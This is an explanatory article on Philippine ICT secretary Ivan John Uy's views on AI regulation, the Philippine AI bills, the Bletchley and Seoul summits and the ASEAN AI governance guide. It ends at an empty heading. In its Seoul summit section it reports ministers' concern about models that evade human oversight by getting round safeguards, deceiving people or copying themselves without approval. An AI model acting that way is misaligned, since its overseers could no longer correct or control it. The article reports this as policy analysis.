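# Ivan John Uy on AI regulation and ASEAN governance

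## Uy's career and the powers of his department

Ivan John Uy is a Filipino lawyer who served as Secretary of Information and Communications Technology under President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. from 30 June 2022 to 6 March 2025. He headed the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), the ministry in charge of internet access, digital government and cybersecurity. His views on artificial intelligence (AI) mattered because Congress had begun to consider bills to regulate it, the Philippines was taking part in the first international summits on AI risk, and he chaired the yearly meeting of ASEAN digital ministers in February 2023. Reporters have also quoted a different Uy on AI rules, Dennis Anthony Uy, a co-founder of the fibre internet company Converge.

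The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a regional bloc made up of the Philippines, Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. Its governments act by agreement, and it has no parliament that could pass a law for all of them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Uy took office, bringing generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, to the general public. The Philippines had an unusual amount at stake because of business process outsourcing (BPO), the call centre and back-office work that Filipinos do for foreign companies. After Marcos met technology companies in San Francisco in November 2023, the presidential broadcaster RTVM (2023) quoted Uy as saying that a leading BPO country would need a workforce that was "AI-enabled" and aware of cybersecurity. The following year, in *Message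 of Support*, the planning secretary, Arsenio Balisacan (2024), named customer service, which is a large part of what call centres sell, among the fields where generative AI promised substantial value.

### From the Supreme Court to the cabinet

Uy studied legal management at the Ateneo de Manila University and earned his law degree from the University of the Philippines in 1988. He also held a Humphrey fellowship at the University of Minnesota. According to a profile Rappler (2022) published when Marcos chose him, Uy rose from legal researcher at the Supreme Court to head of its management information systems office. He was the court's chief information officer under Chief Justice Hilario Davide Jr. and became known for its shift to digital work.

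Uy left the court in 2005. In 2022, Senator Risa Hontiveros asked him about a report that linked his departure to anomalies at the court, in an exchange the Senate published as *Transcript of Interpellation Senator Risa Hontiveros during the Commission on Appointments hearing* (2022). Uy, who had called the report a demolition job, answered that he had always meant to leave when Davide retired, and that a gross salary of 334,000 pesos a year could not put three children through good schools. The exchange ended without any finding against him.

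In July 2010 President Benigno Aquino III made Uy chairman of the Commission on Information and Communications Technology, the forerunner of the DICT. Uy held the post for less than eleven months, until Aquino abolished it in June 2011 and moved the commission's work to the science department. The commission was based on a 2004 executive order, which a later president could undo, and bills to turn it into a full department had failed in the Senate. Uy's main work from that time was the Philippine Digital Strategy, the government's plan for 2011 to 2016. ABS-CBN reported that when Marcos's incoming press secretary announced Uy's selection in May 2022, she cited the strategy, his knowledge of technology law and his work as an arbitrator in international disputes over information technology.

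Between his two government posts, Uy did a good deal of election work. In 2016 he was a consultant to the United Nationalist Alliance, one of the camps that complained about a "hash code" in the results system. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, so observers can use it to check for tampering. Election officials had corrected some names containing the letter ñ without immediately generating a new hash. Uy called this a "breach of the integrity of the electoral process", although Rappler noted that the correction had nothing to do with the results. He later reviewed the automated election system's source code for the Senate side of an oversight panel in the 2019 and 2022 elections. In 2022 the Senate president cited him as the source of a claim that a network upgrade had made the origin of election transmissions untraceable. Other specialists debunked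 the claim.

The government's association of information officers described Uy as an expert in computer forensics, cybercrime, electronic evidence, e-commerce and digital ethics. These are the interests of a lawyer concerned with whether a digital record is genuine and who is responsible if it is not, and none of this work was on AI.

A Philippine cabinet secretary needs the approval of the Commission on Appointments, a body of senators and representatives. Congress adjourned in 2022 before the commission had acted on Uy, so Marcos gave him an ad interim appointment, as Valente reported in *Marcos Reappoints DICT Chief*. The president makes these appointments while Congress is in recess. They take effect at once but lapse if the commission rejects the appointee or if Congress adjourns again before the commission decides.

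### What the department could and could not do

A government can influence how people develop or use AI through instruments of very different strength. A statute, which is an act of Congress, can create an agency, forbid conduct, and punish violations with fines or prison. An agency circular is an order that a government office issues within its existing powers, so a circular on how civil servants may use chatbots, for example, does not bind a private bank. A voluntary guide imposes no duties.

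*Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz, 2026) shows that all of these exist in Southeast Asia. Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, sets heavier obligations for riskier systems. Indonesia issued a circular on AI ethics in 2023. ASEAN has published voluntary guides on AI governance and ethics (2024) and on generative AI (2025), and each member state decides whether and how to use them.

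The DICT's powers come from *Republic Act No. 10844* (2016), which does not mention AI. Section 5 makes the department the executive branch's "primary policy, planning, coordinating, implementing, and administrative entity" for information and communications technology. The commission that Uy chaired in 2010 had almost the same description, but its list also included "regulating", which Congress left out for the new department.

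The department's remaining powers still gave Uy ways to influence AI policy. Under the Act, the DICT draws up national policies that take account of emerging technologies. It also represents the Philippines on such matters in international bodies, in coordination with the foreign ministry, which is the legal basis for Uy's participation in summits and ASEAN meetings. The secretary advises the president on executive orders and on proposals for new laws and regulations. The department is strongest in cybersecurity, because Congress transferred the national cybersecurity plan and the national emergency response team to it and made the secretary chair of the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordination Center. Its remit also covers the BPO industry, because the Act counts call centres and back-office processing among the services the department is meant to promote.

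In the Act, Congress gave the department no power to license AI products, or to inspect or fine companies. The bodies with real regulatory powers, the National Telecommunications Commission and the National Privacy Commission, are attached to the DICT "for policy and program coordination" and still operate under their own charters. The text is in some tension on this point, since it also gives the secretary "executive direction and supervision" over attached agencies. Uy read his authority narrowly. When Hontiveros asked at the 2022 hearing about reform of the radio spectrum, he referred her to the telecommunications commission as the regulator. She also asked why that commission had been slow to obey a court injunction to unblock some news websites. Uy replied that the incident came before his term and that the commission should explain itself. The blocking order did predate him, but the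 court issued its injunction in August 2022, six weeks after he took office.

At a House hearing in May 2024 on House Bill 7396, which proposed a new AI authority, Monchito Ibrahim argued for strengthening the DICT instead because "Walang regulatory power ang DICT" (the DICT has no regulatory power). Ibrahim had been one of Uy's fellow commissioners in 2010 and 2011, and by the time of the hearing he led an industry group called the Alliance of Tech Innovators for the Nation. His remark appears in ABS-CBN's *Govt agencies back creation of body to develop, regulate AI*.

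Ibrahim's claim, taken literally, was overstated. The secretary can make rules to carry out the Act, and the department can set standards for the government's own systems and for networks in places that private companies do not serve. But Ibrahim was right on the question before the House, because the DICT's founding law gave it no power to act against a private firm that trained a model or a bank that used one to turn down loans. The privacy commission might act if such a company misused personal data, and the police might if it committed a crime, but neither would be AI regulation by Uy's department.

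Lack of money also limited Uy's department, possibly more than its limited legal powers did. In December 2022 Uy told the Commission on Appointments that his cybersecurity budget had shrunk by half that year and that he had no funds for cybersecurity equipment, even though cybersecurity was the field where his legal mandate was clearest. At the 2024 hearing one of his undersecretaries, David Almirol Jr., told the House committee that the department had lost its division for emerging technologies for lack of funds and would need a bigger budget to work on AI. Without such a unit, the department could have done little with new legal powers. In July 2024 Balisacan acknowledged a similar problem across the government, telling officials and businesspeople that limited capacity in public institutions was hindering AI oversight.

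### An AI policy with several owners

Balisacan was speaking at the launch of the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0. The Department of Trade and Industry, not the DICT, had written both this roadmap and the first one, in 2021. The trade department treated AI mainly as a source of growth and aimed to make the Philippines an "AI Center of Excellence". Balisacan quoted an estimate that the economy could gain 2.6 trillion pesos a year if businesses adopted AI. The trade department's Center for AI Research opened at the same event. Balisacan thanked the department for championing AI and did not mention the DICT, although he spent part of the speech on faster internet and data storage, which the DICT handles.

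The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) had its own programme of AI research. Its staff also represent the country in technical work. DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes* describes how a Philippine delegation to an international committee on AI standards received two draft standards to review. When UNESCO finished assessing the country's readiness for AI, in November 2025, the science secretary received the report, according to DOST.

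By 2026 the science department led the national AI strategy, and more agencies had become involved. Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz, writing as fellows and scholars of the research group AI Safety Diliman, found that the education department was issuing guidelines for schools and running the research centre that the trade department had started. The planning ministry was finishing a governance framework. The DICT had worked with the Civil Service Commission on rules for the government's own use of AI. No statute or executive order named any of these agencies as the lead, and members of Congress had filed at least 50 bills and resolutions on AI. The three argued that coordination was more urgent than a single comprehensive law, and that the government could achieve it by designating an existing agency or creating an interagency body.

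Uy's statements on how the Philippines should regulate AI did not set rules. He could recommend a bill, negotiate a text abroad, or issue guidance to government offices. Only Congress or a regulator with its own charter could impose binding duties on private companies, and another cabinet member led the drafting of economic strategy. He influenced AI law largely through persuasion, which is a reason to look closely at his arguments.

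### Resignation and successors

Marcos accepted Uy's resignation on 6 March 2025. The Inquirer's report, *DICT Secretary Ivan John Uy resigns* (2025), noted that nobody had given a reason. Uy was the third cabinet member to leave in less than a month. The president was reviewing his secretaries' performance at the time, but the palace did not link Uy's departure to the review. The department's tribute the next day, in Manila Bulletin's *DICT confirms Uy’s resignation, assures public of continued services* (2025), credited him with the eGovPH app, an online travel declaration, a system for local governments and a reporting tool, all digital government services, but did not list AI policy among his achievements.

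Three people have led the department since Uy left. Undersecretary Paul Mercado took charge on 10 March 2025 (ABS-CBN, *Paul Mercado is new DICT officer-in-charge after Ivan Uy’s exit*) and held the post for ten days. Marcos then appointed Henry Aguda, a former chief executive of UnionDigital Bank (Cabato, 2025, *Marcos names digital technocrat Henry Aguda new DICT chief*). Aguda stayed until October 2026, when the palace accepted his resignation (Murcia, 2026, *Aguda resignation accepted; possible DICT successors emerge*). On 13 October, Marcos made an ad interim appointment of Robert Joseph de Claro, a computer science graduate who had been running the state pension fund (Estrada, 2026, *Who is DICT’s new chief Robert de Claro?*). De Claro took office on 19 October, promising cheaper internet, better telecoms service and faster licensing of internet providers (Newsbytes.PH, 2026, *New DICT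 chief vows to lower Internet costs, streamline licensing*).

Uy has stayed mostly out of view. He appears to have taken no public role in AI policy, or commented publicly on it, since he resigned. He did attend the DICT's tenth anniversary celebration in June 2026 alongside its first secretary, Rodolfo Salalima, as Newsbytes.PH reported in *Ex-DICT chiefs attend agency's 10th anniversary rites* (2026).

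## Uy's case for regulating AI without over-legislating

Uy gave his views on AI law in a handful of interviews and speeches between March 2023 and January 2025. At first he talked mostly about the dangers of AI. His best-known warning against over-legislating came near the end of his term, when several AI bills were pending in the House of Representatives.

In March 2023, Uy feared that AI would lead to a rigid society in which machines apply the rules and nobody has the discretion to bend them, and that students would stop thinking critically. As an example of the first fear, he cited a judge in Colombia who had used ChatGPT in a case. The judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, asked the chatbot about an autistic child's medical fees and quoted its answers in his ruling. The example supports Uy's fear only weakly, because Padilla made the decision himself instead of leaving it to the software.

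Three months later, Uy was worried about the technology itself. In Cruz's *DICT braces for AI boom, warns it may displace workers*, which ABS-CBN published on 15 June 2023 and Panay News reprinted, he called AI "emotionless" and "pure logic and intelligence", with no morality or ethics. He said AI was developing faster than anyone had expected and could become dangerous and destructive without proper government regulation.

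In March 2024, Uy told a ministerial conference of the Summit for Democracy in Seoul that democracies must "align emerging technologies such as AI with human values, ethics, and principles". According to the Philippine Embassy in Seoul (2024), he then described the national AI strategy and its plans for training Filipino workers, but the embassy's account mentions no new law.

At a media forum in Manila on 29 January 2025, Uy said, "Legislation should strike a balance. Because with innovation, over-legislation can stymie innovation" (Inquirer, *DICT chief: AI regulation must balance innovation, governance*, 2025). By over-legislation he meant rules so heavy that they would destroy the country's chances to use AI. He also asked for "good governance policies" to keep AI safe and ethical, and said the Philippines should look at how the rest of the world was dealing with AI.

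Three weeks later, shortly before Uy left office, his undersecretary for industry development, Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, cited his caution against "over-regulation" while explaining that the department was taking charge of work on AI standards and a regulatory framework (Ronda, 2025, *DICT leads creation of AI regulations*). She thought this work needed centralised leadership. By May 2025, after Uy had gone, she was making her own case for "urgent" AI governance (Batapa-Sigue, 2025, *Promoting Trust in Ethical Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

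### The House bills and the May 2024 hearing

House Bill 7396 is one of four bills that suggest what Uy might have considered too much law. Representative Robert Ace Barbers introduced it on 1 March 2023, according to *AI regulation underway in Congress* (Espinosa, 2024). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Development Authority to oversee AI development and deployment. The authority's board would have included the DICT, the science and justice departments, the privacy commission, the police, the national intelligence agency and outside experts. Barbers called the need for the authority urgent and wanted it to act as a "guardrail", the Inquirer reported in *Lawmaker seeks to regulate use of AI technologies* (2023).

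House Bill 7913 proposed an AI bill of rights, including a right against algorithmic discrimination and a right to opt out of AI systems. House Bill 9448 would have stopped employers from using AI as the main basis for hiring or firing people. House Bill 10567 would have imposed fines of up to 5 million pesos on people who made or distributed deepfakes without disclosing the manipulation. Uy made his remark about over-legislation while the House was considering the deepfake bill, with the May 2025 elections approaching.

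Emerson Bañez, a law professor at the University of the Philippines, argued in a commentary republished by the UP College of Law (2024) that House Bill 9448 had serious drafting problems. The bill put automation under the same rules as AI and defined automation as using machinery to perform tasks with minimal human intervention, a definition that covers washing machines. Bañez pointed out that businesses might have to account for jobs lost to anything with an integrated circuit. He did not put all the blame on Congress, since industry hype and shifting research priorities had already muddled the meaning of "AI".

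The House committee on information and communications technology took up House Bill 7396 in May 2024. Representatives of the DICT and the justice, education, agriculture and interior departments told the committee that they agreed with the bill's provisions, ABS-CBN reported. Batapa-Sigue spoke mostly about growth, and cited a forecast that the AI economy could grow by as much as $15 trillion by 2030. The science department wanted the AI bills to be consistent with existing laws on data privacy, cybercrime and consumer protection. Monchito Ibrahim, the industry convenor who wanted a stronger DICT, said it was too early for a new agency. Dominic Ligot, the founder of Data Ethics PH, took no side on the agency but wanted quick action, because criminals were already using AI and the police lacked the means to respond. The committee agreed to set up a working group to merge the bills.

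No statement has been found from Congress, the state news agency or his own department in which Uy calls a national AI law premature, though people sometimes credit him with that view. He opposed over-legislation, which leaves room for some legislation. Ibrahim and Senator Grace Poe both came closer to calling a law premature. Ibrahim, however, was talking about a new agency, while Poe warned against rushing to pass an AI law without proper consultation, as CoinGeek reported.

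### The argument step by step

Uy never laid out his reasoning in full, but his statements of 2023 and 2025 add up to something like this:

1. AI is dangerous if governments do not regulate it.
2. Too much law destroys the benefits of AI.
3. AI is a worldwide issue, so the Philippines should look at what other countries are doing.
4. Therefore, Philippine law should strike a balance between innovation and governance.

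Even the industry supported the claim about danger. In 2023 the Analytics & Artificial Intelligence Association of the Philippines asked the government to regulate the makers of AI systems, according to Atienza in *Philippine regulators told to empower users, workers to tackle AI threats*. Uy's reason for the claim, that AI has no emotions or morals, is weaker, because the same is true of a spreadsheet, which nobody thinks needs a regulator. "Pure logic" is also a poor description of a chatbot, since, as Bañez noted, these systems get their human-like behaviour largely from an enormous amount of data that people produced. A hiring program trained on a company's past decisions may discriminate because the company's managers did.

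What a law should do depends on the source of the trouble. If the trouble is that machines lack moral sense, the obvious remedy is to keep a person in charge of important decisions. If it comes from the data, a regulator has to examine what data companies train their systems on and whose consent they obtained. Bañez thought the House bills neglected those questions, and Uy's statements on regulation did not address them either. By January 2025 Uy was mainly describing a different danger, people using AI to spread disinformation. A law against that would punish people who misuse AI but might not impose any duties on the companies that develop it.

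His claim that over-legislation can stymie innovation is modest, and House Bill 9448 supports it. A law that held companies responsible for every job lost to a machine would discourage them from buying machines. It is harder to say what kind of innovation was at stake. Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, argued that Congress was trying to regulate an AI economy the country does not have. If so, strict duties on developers would do little damage at home but also achieve little, because the country has few developers. Uy spoke of "opportunities to utilize" AI, so he may have been thinking mostly of Filipino businesses that buy AI from abroad. His point would then apply more to rules on how a bank or a call centre may use AI than to rules on how companies train it.

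Too little law can also deter businesses. Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at a Singapore university, argued in Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance* (2025) that unclear rules could send investors to countries with clearer ones. Neither Uy nor Enriquez estimated the losses, so there is no good way to tell which effect is larger. The two arguments are compatible, since a short, clear statute might suit investors better than a sprawling one or none.

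Other countries' approaches offer less guidance than Uy's advice suggests, because governments disagree about how to regulate AI. Nine days before he gave the advice, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety, and four days after it, the European Union's first bans on certain uses of AI took effect. Asian governments also disagree. Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz contrast Vietnam's risk-based statute with Singapore, which relies on model frameworks and has no single AI law, and with Japan, whose law mainly promotes AI. China writes separate rules for particular applications.

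The three think Singapore can manage without a statute because its government is unusually capable, and that other states may need clearer legal anchors. This complicates the case for a light approach in the Philippines, because the DICT was short of money and AI staff. But a strict law also needs staff to enforce it. In their view, a government's ability to carry out its rules matters more than whose model it follows.

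Uy's argument is weakest in its call for "balance". He did not say how serious a harm must be to justify a law, or how much lost innovation would be too much, so almost anyone can agree with him. His successor, Henry Aguda, said in May 2026 that AI governance could not be about choosing between innovation and protection, according to BusinessWorld's *AI adoption urgency rises as Philippines risks missing growth gains* (2026). A month later, Representative Javier Miguel Benitez used nearly the same formula, "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk", to promote a bill that would create a national AI commission, as reported by Bayoran in *Benitez pushes balanced AI regulation*. If the formula fits both a minister's general caution and a new regulator, legislators cannot use it to decide how to vote.

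Uy's own department, the DICT, had a better test in a draft circular on AI in government, which it wrote with the Civil Service Commission. According to Law.asia's *Artificial intelligence and the law in the Philippines*, the draft required an agency's use of AI to be justified, appropriate to its context, no more than necessary, and proportionate to a legitimate aim. These conditions are for agencies that use AI, but a legislator could apply much the same ones to a bill. The deepfake bill would probably meet them fairly well, since it names a harm and mainly requires disclosure, but House Bill 9448 would not, because of its definition of automation.

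### Whether his statements fit together

Uy said in 2023 that AI could become destructive without regulation, and in 2025 that law can stymie innovation. These statements are consistent if he wanted firm laws against particular harms and only a light general law on AI. This is an interpretation, since he never drew that distinction himself. His call for laws against online crime supports it, as does his singling out of disinformation when he discussed misuse in January 2025.

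The May 2024 hearing counts against this reading. House Bill 7396 was a general law that would create a new oversight body, and Uy's department agreed with it. His undersecretaries spoke for the department, and agreeing with a bill in committee commits a department to very little, but they would hardly have backed it if he had been known to oppose broad AI laws. A more mundane explanation is that he stressed whatever suited the occasion. In June 2023 the public was still getting used to ChatGPT, while in January 2025 reporters were asking about a pending bill. The evidence is too thin to choose between these readings with much confidence.

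### The complaint that the government was too slow

Uy's critics saw over-legislation as a hypothetical danger when there was still no AI law. Enriquez, writing shortly before the May 2025 elections, counted at least six AI bills in the House, all still in committee. They would lapse with the outgoing Congress, and their sponsors would have to refile them in July. The executive had not filled the gap with its own policies. The election commission had issued rules against deepfakes in campaigning, and the DICT had announced it was preparing a similar directive, but Enriquez warned that agencies acting separately could end up with overlapping mandates.

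Uy's caution probably did little to hold up the AI bills. He could not make Congress vote, and Enriquez himself noted that bills on cheaper internet and digital government had taken nearly the whole three-year Congress, even though President Marcos had made them priorities.

The criticism is stronger for measures that did not need a vote. In December 2024 the privacy commission issued its *Guidelines on the Application of Republic Act No. 10173* (2024), which explain how the existing data privacy law covers AI systems that process personal data. The circular on AI in government took far longer. The DICT and the Civil Service Commission held a public consultation on it on 29 April 2024, and the Civil Service Commission's *Public Consultation on the Proposed Principles and Guidelines* (2024) described plans for each agency to write its own AI policy, with penalties for breaking it. The circular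 had still not been issued when Uy left office more than ten months after the consultation.

### Rules and bills since Uy left

The two agencies issued the circular on 9 June 2026, more than two years after the consultation. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as a set of principles for the whole public sector, with requirements on governance, accountability and data protection. Agencies must also ensure that their suppliers meet the same standards, so the circular reaches some private companies through government contracts.

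Other institutions had meanwhile dealt with both of Uy's worries of March 2023 without a statute. On 18 February 2026 the Supreme Court, where he once ran the computer systems, adopted a framework that covers justices, court employees and outside vendors, according to Manila Bulletin's *Supreme Court adopts AI governance framework for the judiciary* (2026). The court must approve any AI tool before judges or staff use it. "Human control must be paramount in any use of AI," the justices wrote, as quoted in the Inquirer's *SC: AI must only help, ‘not replace,’ human judgment*. Two days later the education department signed a 49-page order on AI in schools, which also calls for a "human-centered" approach, according to *DepEd issues AI policy* (2026). The central bank issued a set of principles for financial firms, which Baker McKenzie's *Philippines BSP releases AI governance framework* (2026)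 describes as voluntary.

Marcos sounded unsure about a general law. In October 2025 lawmakers were backing his call for a regulatory framework, as Manila Bulletin's *Bicol solons back PBBM's call for AI regulatory framework* (2025) reported. On 9 December a student asked him whether the country would have nationwide AI rules. "Legislation is always years behind technology," he replied, according to the official transcript of the BBM Podcast (2025), because most legislators do not immediately understand it. He then asked, "So, what will you legislate?" Gita-Carlos's *PBBM eyes AI regulation amid rise of fake news, cyberbullying*, published by the state news agency, presented this as a call for regulation. Marcos did say the country had to watch for fake news and disinformation, but he did not commit to any particular law. While Uy had worried that a law might harm innovation, Marcos doubted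 that legislators knew enough to write one.

The new Congress had many proposals on AI. In *House Bill No. 73*, Bernadette Barbers revived the AI authority of House Bill 7396. She represents the same district as the earlier bill's author. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) explains that House Bills 2827 and 3195 each list five fundamental rights in relation to AI. Senator Pia Cayetano also filed a bill to regulate AI.

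By June 2026 the House had passed a narrower bill against troll farms and fake accounts. According to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026), it also covers AI-made images, video and audio released without disclosure and with intent to mislead. Uy may have preferred this kind of targeted law, but a narrow law can also overreach. Media advocates feared that an anti-disinformation bill would threaten free speech and wanted Congress to prioritize a comprehensive AI framework, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*.

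Benitez presented the main general proposal to business leaders on 30 June 2026. His working group had merged 26 House bills, three resolutions and a privilege speech into a substitute bill. The bill would set up a Philippine AI Commission in phases, give AI users a bill of rights, and ban some uses, including AI-made abuse imagery and election manipulation. The commission would sit under the DICT, which is close to what Ibrahim asked for in 2024. It could not use its powers until it met set standards of readiness.

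Benitez's bill is closer to a workable balance than anything Uy proposed, because it separates uses that the law should ban immediately from those that can wait for a competent regulator. The text was still open to changes when Benitez presented it, and his group planned to resume work on 13 July. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the House had passed it, and the Philippines still had no general law on AI.

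## What the Philippines agreed to at Bletchley, at Seoul and in ASEAN

While Congress was considering its AI bills, the Philippines joined declarations at summits in Britain and South Korea on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It also endorsed an ASEAN guide for organisations, such as banks, that use AI in ordinary business. Neither the declarations nor the guide is legally binding.

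### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the Philippines, Indonesia and Singapore, and the European Union agreed to a declaration there. The declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". The definition also covers some specialised systems that are equally capable and could cause harm. Because it depends on which models are most advanced at the time, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 would be far behind by 2026.

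The countries agreed that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether people misuse them or developers fail to control them. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They thought the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers, who should test their systems and be open about how they plan to limit dangerous capabilities. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies to address them, each according to its own circumstances and laws.

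This required little of the Philippines, which had no company developing frontier models. The declaration also recommended "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, close to what Uy argued for in January 2025.

It is unclear whether Uy went to Bletchley. Two weeks before the summit, the British embassy in Manila held a round table on AI for officials, academics and businesspeople. The UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador* announced that the DICT would represent the Philippines at the summit, and quoted Undersecretary Batapa-Sigue on what the department hoped to learn through "Secretary Ivan John Uy's participation". But this was only a plan, and the declaration lists only countries. Rappler's report on the declaration included no comment from Uy. Batapa-Sigue (2025) later wrote in *AI Governance with Purpose*, an account of the department's work, that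 the Philippines took part, but she did not say who went. Her account is also generous to Uy, crediting his leadership with a meeting held in April 2025, a month after he resigned.

Uy may well have attended, but there seems to be no published confirmation that he did, or any published comment by him on the declaration. When he spoke about AI in San Francisco two weeks later, RTVM quoted him on workforce skills and cybersecurity, not on catastrophic risks.

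### The "board of AI Safety"

In March 2024 Uy represented the Philippines at the Summit for Democracy in Seoul, where he made his remark about aligning AI with human values. He also wanted international partners to help limit the disruptive effects of AI on the 2025 Philippine elections. The Philippine Embassy in Seoul also said that the Philippines was one of 27 countries that "sit on the board of AI Safety", and that Uy looked forward to the AI summit there that May.

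No well-known international body had that name, and the embassy may have meant the expert panel that advised on the International AI Safety Report. Governments had backed the report, a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI, at Bletchley. The DICT nominated Dominic Ligot to the panel, according to SAMENA Trends (2025). Ligot pressed for attention to job losses in developing economies, the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research, and fake content. He also urged quick action at the House hearing in May 2024.

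The number does not quite match, because Batapa-Sigue said about 30 countries were involved in the report. The embassy may instead have been counting the 27 countries at Bletchley other than Britain, the host. Either way, "board" was misleading. A place on the panel let the Philippines comment on a scientific report but gave it no authority over AI companies or other governments.

### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

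Uy's part in the Seoul AI summit is better documented. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Philippines among the participating governments, and Batapa-Sigue (2024) names Uy as one of the ministers who met on 22 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, took part in the Seoul summit but did not adopt the statement.

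The ministers described possible severe risks more specifically than the governments at Bletchley had. One example was a model that could give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model that could evade or tended to evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

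The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without measures to reduce them. For example, testers might find that a new model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps to make a dangerous pathogen. If governments had already agreed that this ability crossed a threshold, they could expect the developer to add safeguards before releasing the model, or not to release it at all. But the ministers set no thresholds in Seoul. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and did not say what should happen to a developer whose model crossed a threshold.

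Some of the statement applied to the Philippines even though the country had no frontier developer. The ministers recognised that governments had a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their own countries, and Filipinos could use ChatGPT. The DICT, which had lost its emerging technologies division, could hardly have tested such models itself and would have had to rely on foreign AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The ministers planned for these institutes to share good practices and, where appropriate, their testing datasets.

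Uy said of the summit that it was crucial to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity", according to Batapa-Sigue. These are the three goals in the statement's full title. He did not mention thresholds, weapons or models that evade oversight. In early 2025 SAMENA Trends paraphrased him as saying that responsible AI meant balancing its capabilities against its safety, which is no more specific. He probably came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in June 2023, before either summit, when he warned that AI could become destructive without regulation.

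### How the ASEAN guide works

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics covers much more ordinary systems. ASEAN wrote it for organisations that commercially develop or use "traditional AI", which is software that classifies data or makes predictions and recommendations. It does not replace any country's laws.

The guide has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Transparency means telling people when an organisation uses AI and what data the system relies on. Explainability means being able to tell them why the system reached a decision, in terms they can understand. A robust system can cope with errors and unexpected input.

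The guide has four components for putting these principles into practice: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with the people affected. It mentions predicting whether consumers are creditworthy as a current use of AI. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, for example, would start by deciding who is responsible for the software, perhaps a committee of lending, legal and technical staff.

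The bank would then assess the risk, including how likely the software is to make mistakes and how much harm they could do, and use that to choose one of three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the software recommends a decision and a loan officer makes it. With a human over the loop, the software decides routine cases while an officer monitors it and can take over. With a human out of the loop, the software acts by itself. A wrong refusal could stop a family from buying a home, so the bank would probably keep an officer in the loop for mortgages. It might let the software decide small repeat loans under supervision, and let it work alone only on tasks such as checking that an application is complete.

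Operations management covers the data and testing. If most of the bank's past borrowers had salaried jobs in Manila, the software might learn to reject farmers and market vendors who would have repaid their loans. The bank should look for such gaps before it builds the system, and keep testing for bias afterwards. The guide suggests counterfactual testing, which here could mean changing an applicant's sex from female to male and seeing whether the decision changes. The bank should also tell applicants that it uses AI, and explain to those it rejects which factors mattered most.

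If the bank did none of this, the guide would not give a rejected applicant any right to compensation or even an explanation. She would have to rely on Philippine law, such as the Data Privacy Act.

### Uy at the digital ministers' meetings

Uy chaired the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting on the island of Boracay in February 2023. The Inquirer's *3rd ADGMIN presses for Asean inclusive, human-centric, sustainable digital future* (2023) lists the development of the guide among the meeting's reports and agreements, but the idea was older. Uy named AI governance and ethics as one of the topics of the 2022 projects, and ASEAN's digital masterplan for the years to 2025 had already called for regional guidance on the subject. His priorities as chair were a safe cyberspace, citizen-centric governance, digital inclusion and an innovation-driven economy.

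Singapore probably influenced the guide more than Uy did. The guide has the same four components as Singapore's 2020 model AI framework, which it cites. *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) described a collaborative process in which all the member states, partner countries and industry gave their views. Batapa-Sigue's claim that the Philippines helped shape the guide is therefore plausible, but she did not say what the country contributed.

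The ministers endorsed the guide in Singapore in February 2024, at a meeting chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, which Uy attended as outgoing chair. In their joint statement (ASEAN, 2024), they also welcomed a proposal for a working group on AI governance, whose early work would include generative AI. Batapa-Sigue (2024) summarised several speeches Uy gave that week, on topics including cybersecurity, public services, women in technology, cross-border data flows and a "smart village" project on Sacol Island. Her summaries include no remarks by him on the AI guide.

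Uy led the Philippine delegation again in Bangkok in January 2025, when the ministers adopted a supplement on generative AI. The Philippine Embassy in Bangkok (2025) reported his remarks about the eGovPH app and Philippine progress in cybersecurity. He also signed a digital cooperation agreement with Thailand that included emerging technologies. The Thai prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, urged ASEAN to lead in shaping global AI governance.

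ASEAN wrote the supplement for policymakers. It covers six risks: mistakes and the tendency to treat software as human, false information, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, loss of privacy, and bias. It makes recommendations in nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, safety research and ways to show where content came from. It leaves frontier risks "for future consideration", describing them as not widespread in ASEAN at the time.

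At Bletchley the Philippines had agreed that understanding frontier risks was "especially urgent". A region that develops few advanced models may have good reason to deal with fraud and bias first, but models developed and sold elsewhere could still put its people at risk. A criminal abroad, for example, could use one to attack a Philippine hospital.

### Voluntary rules or a regional law

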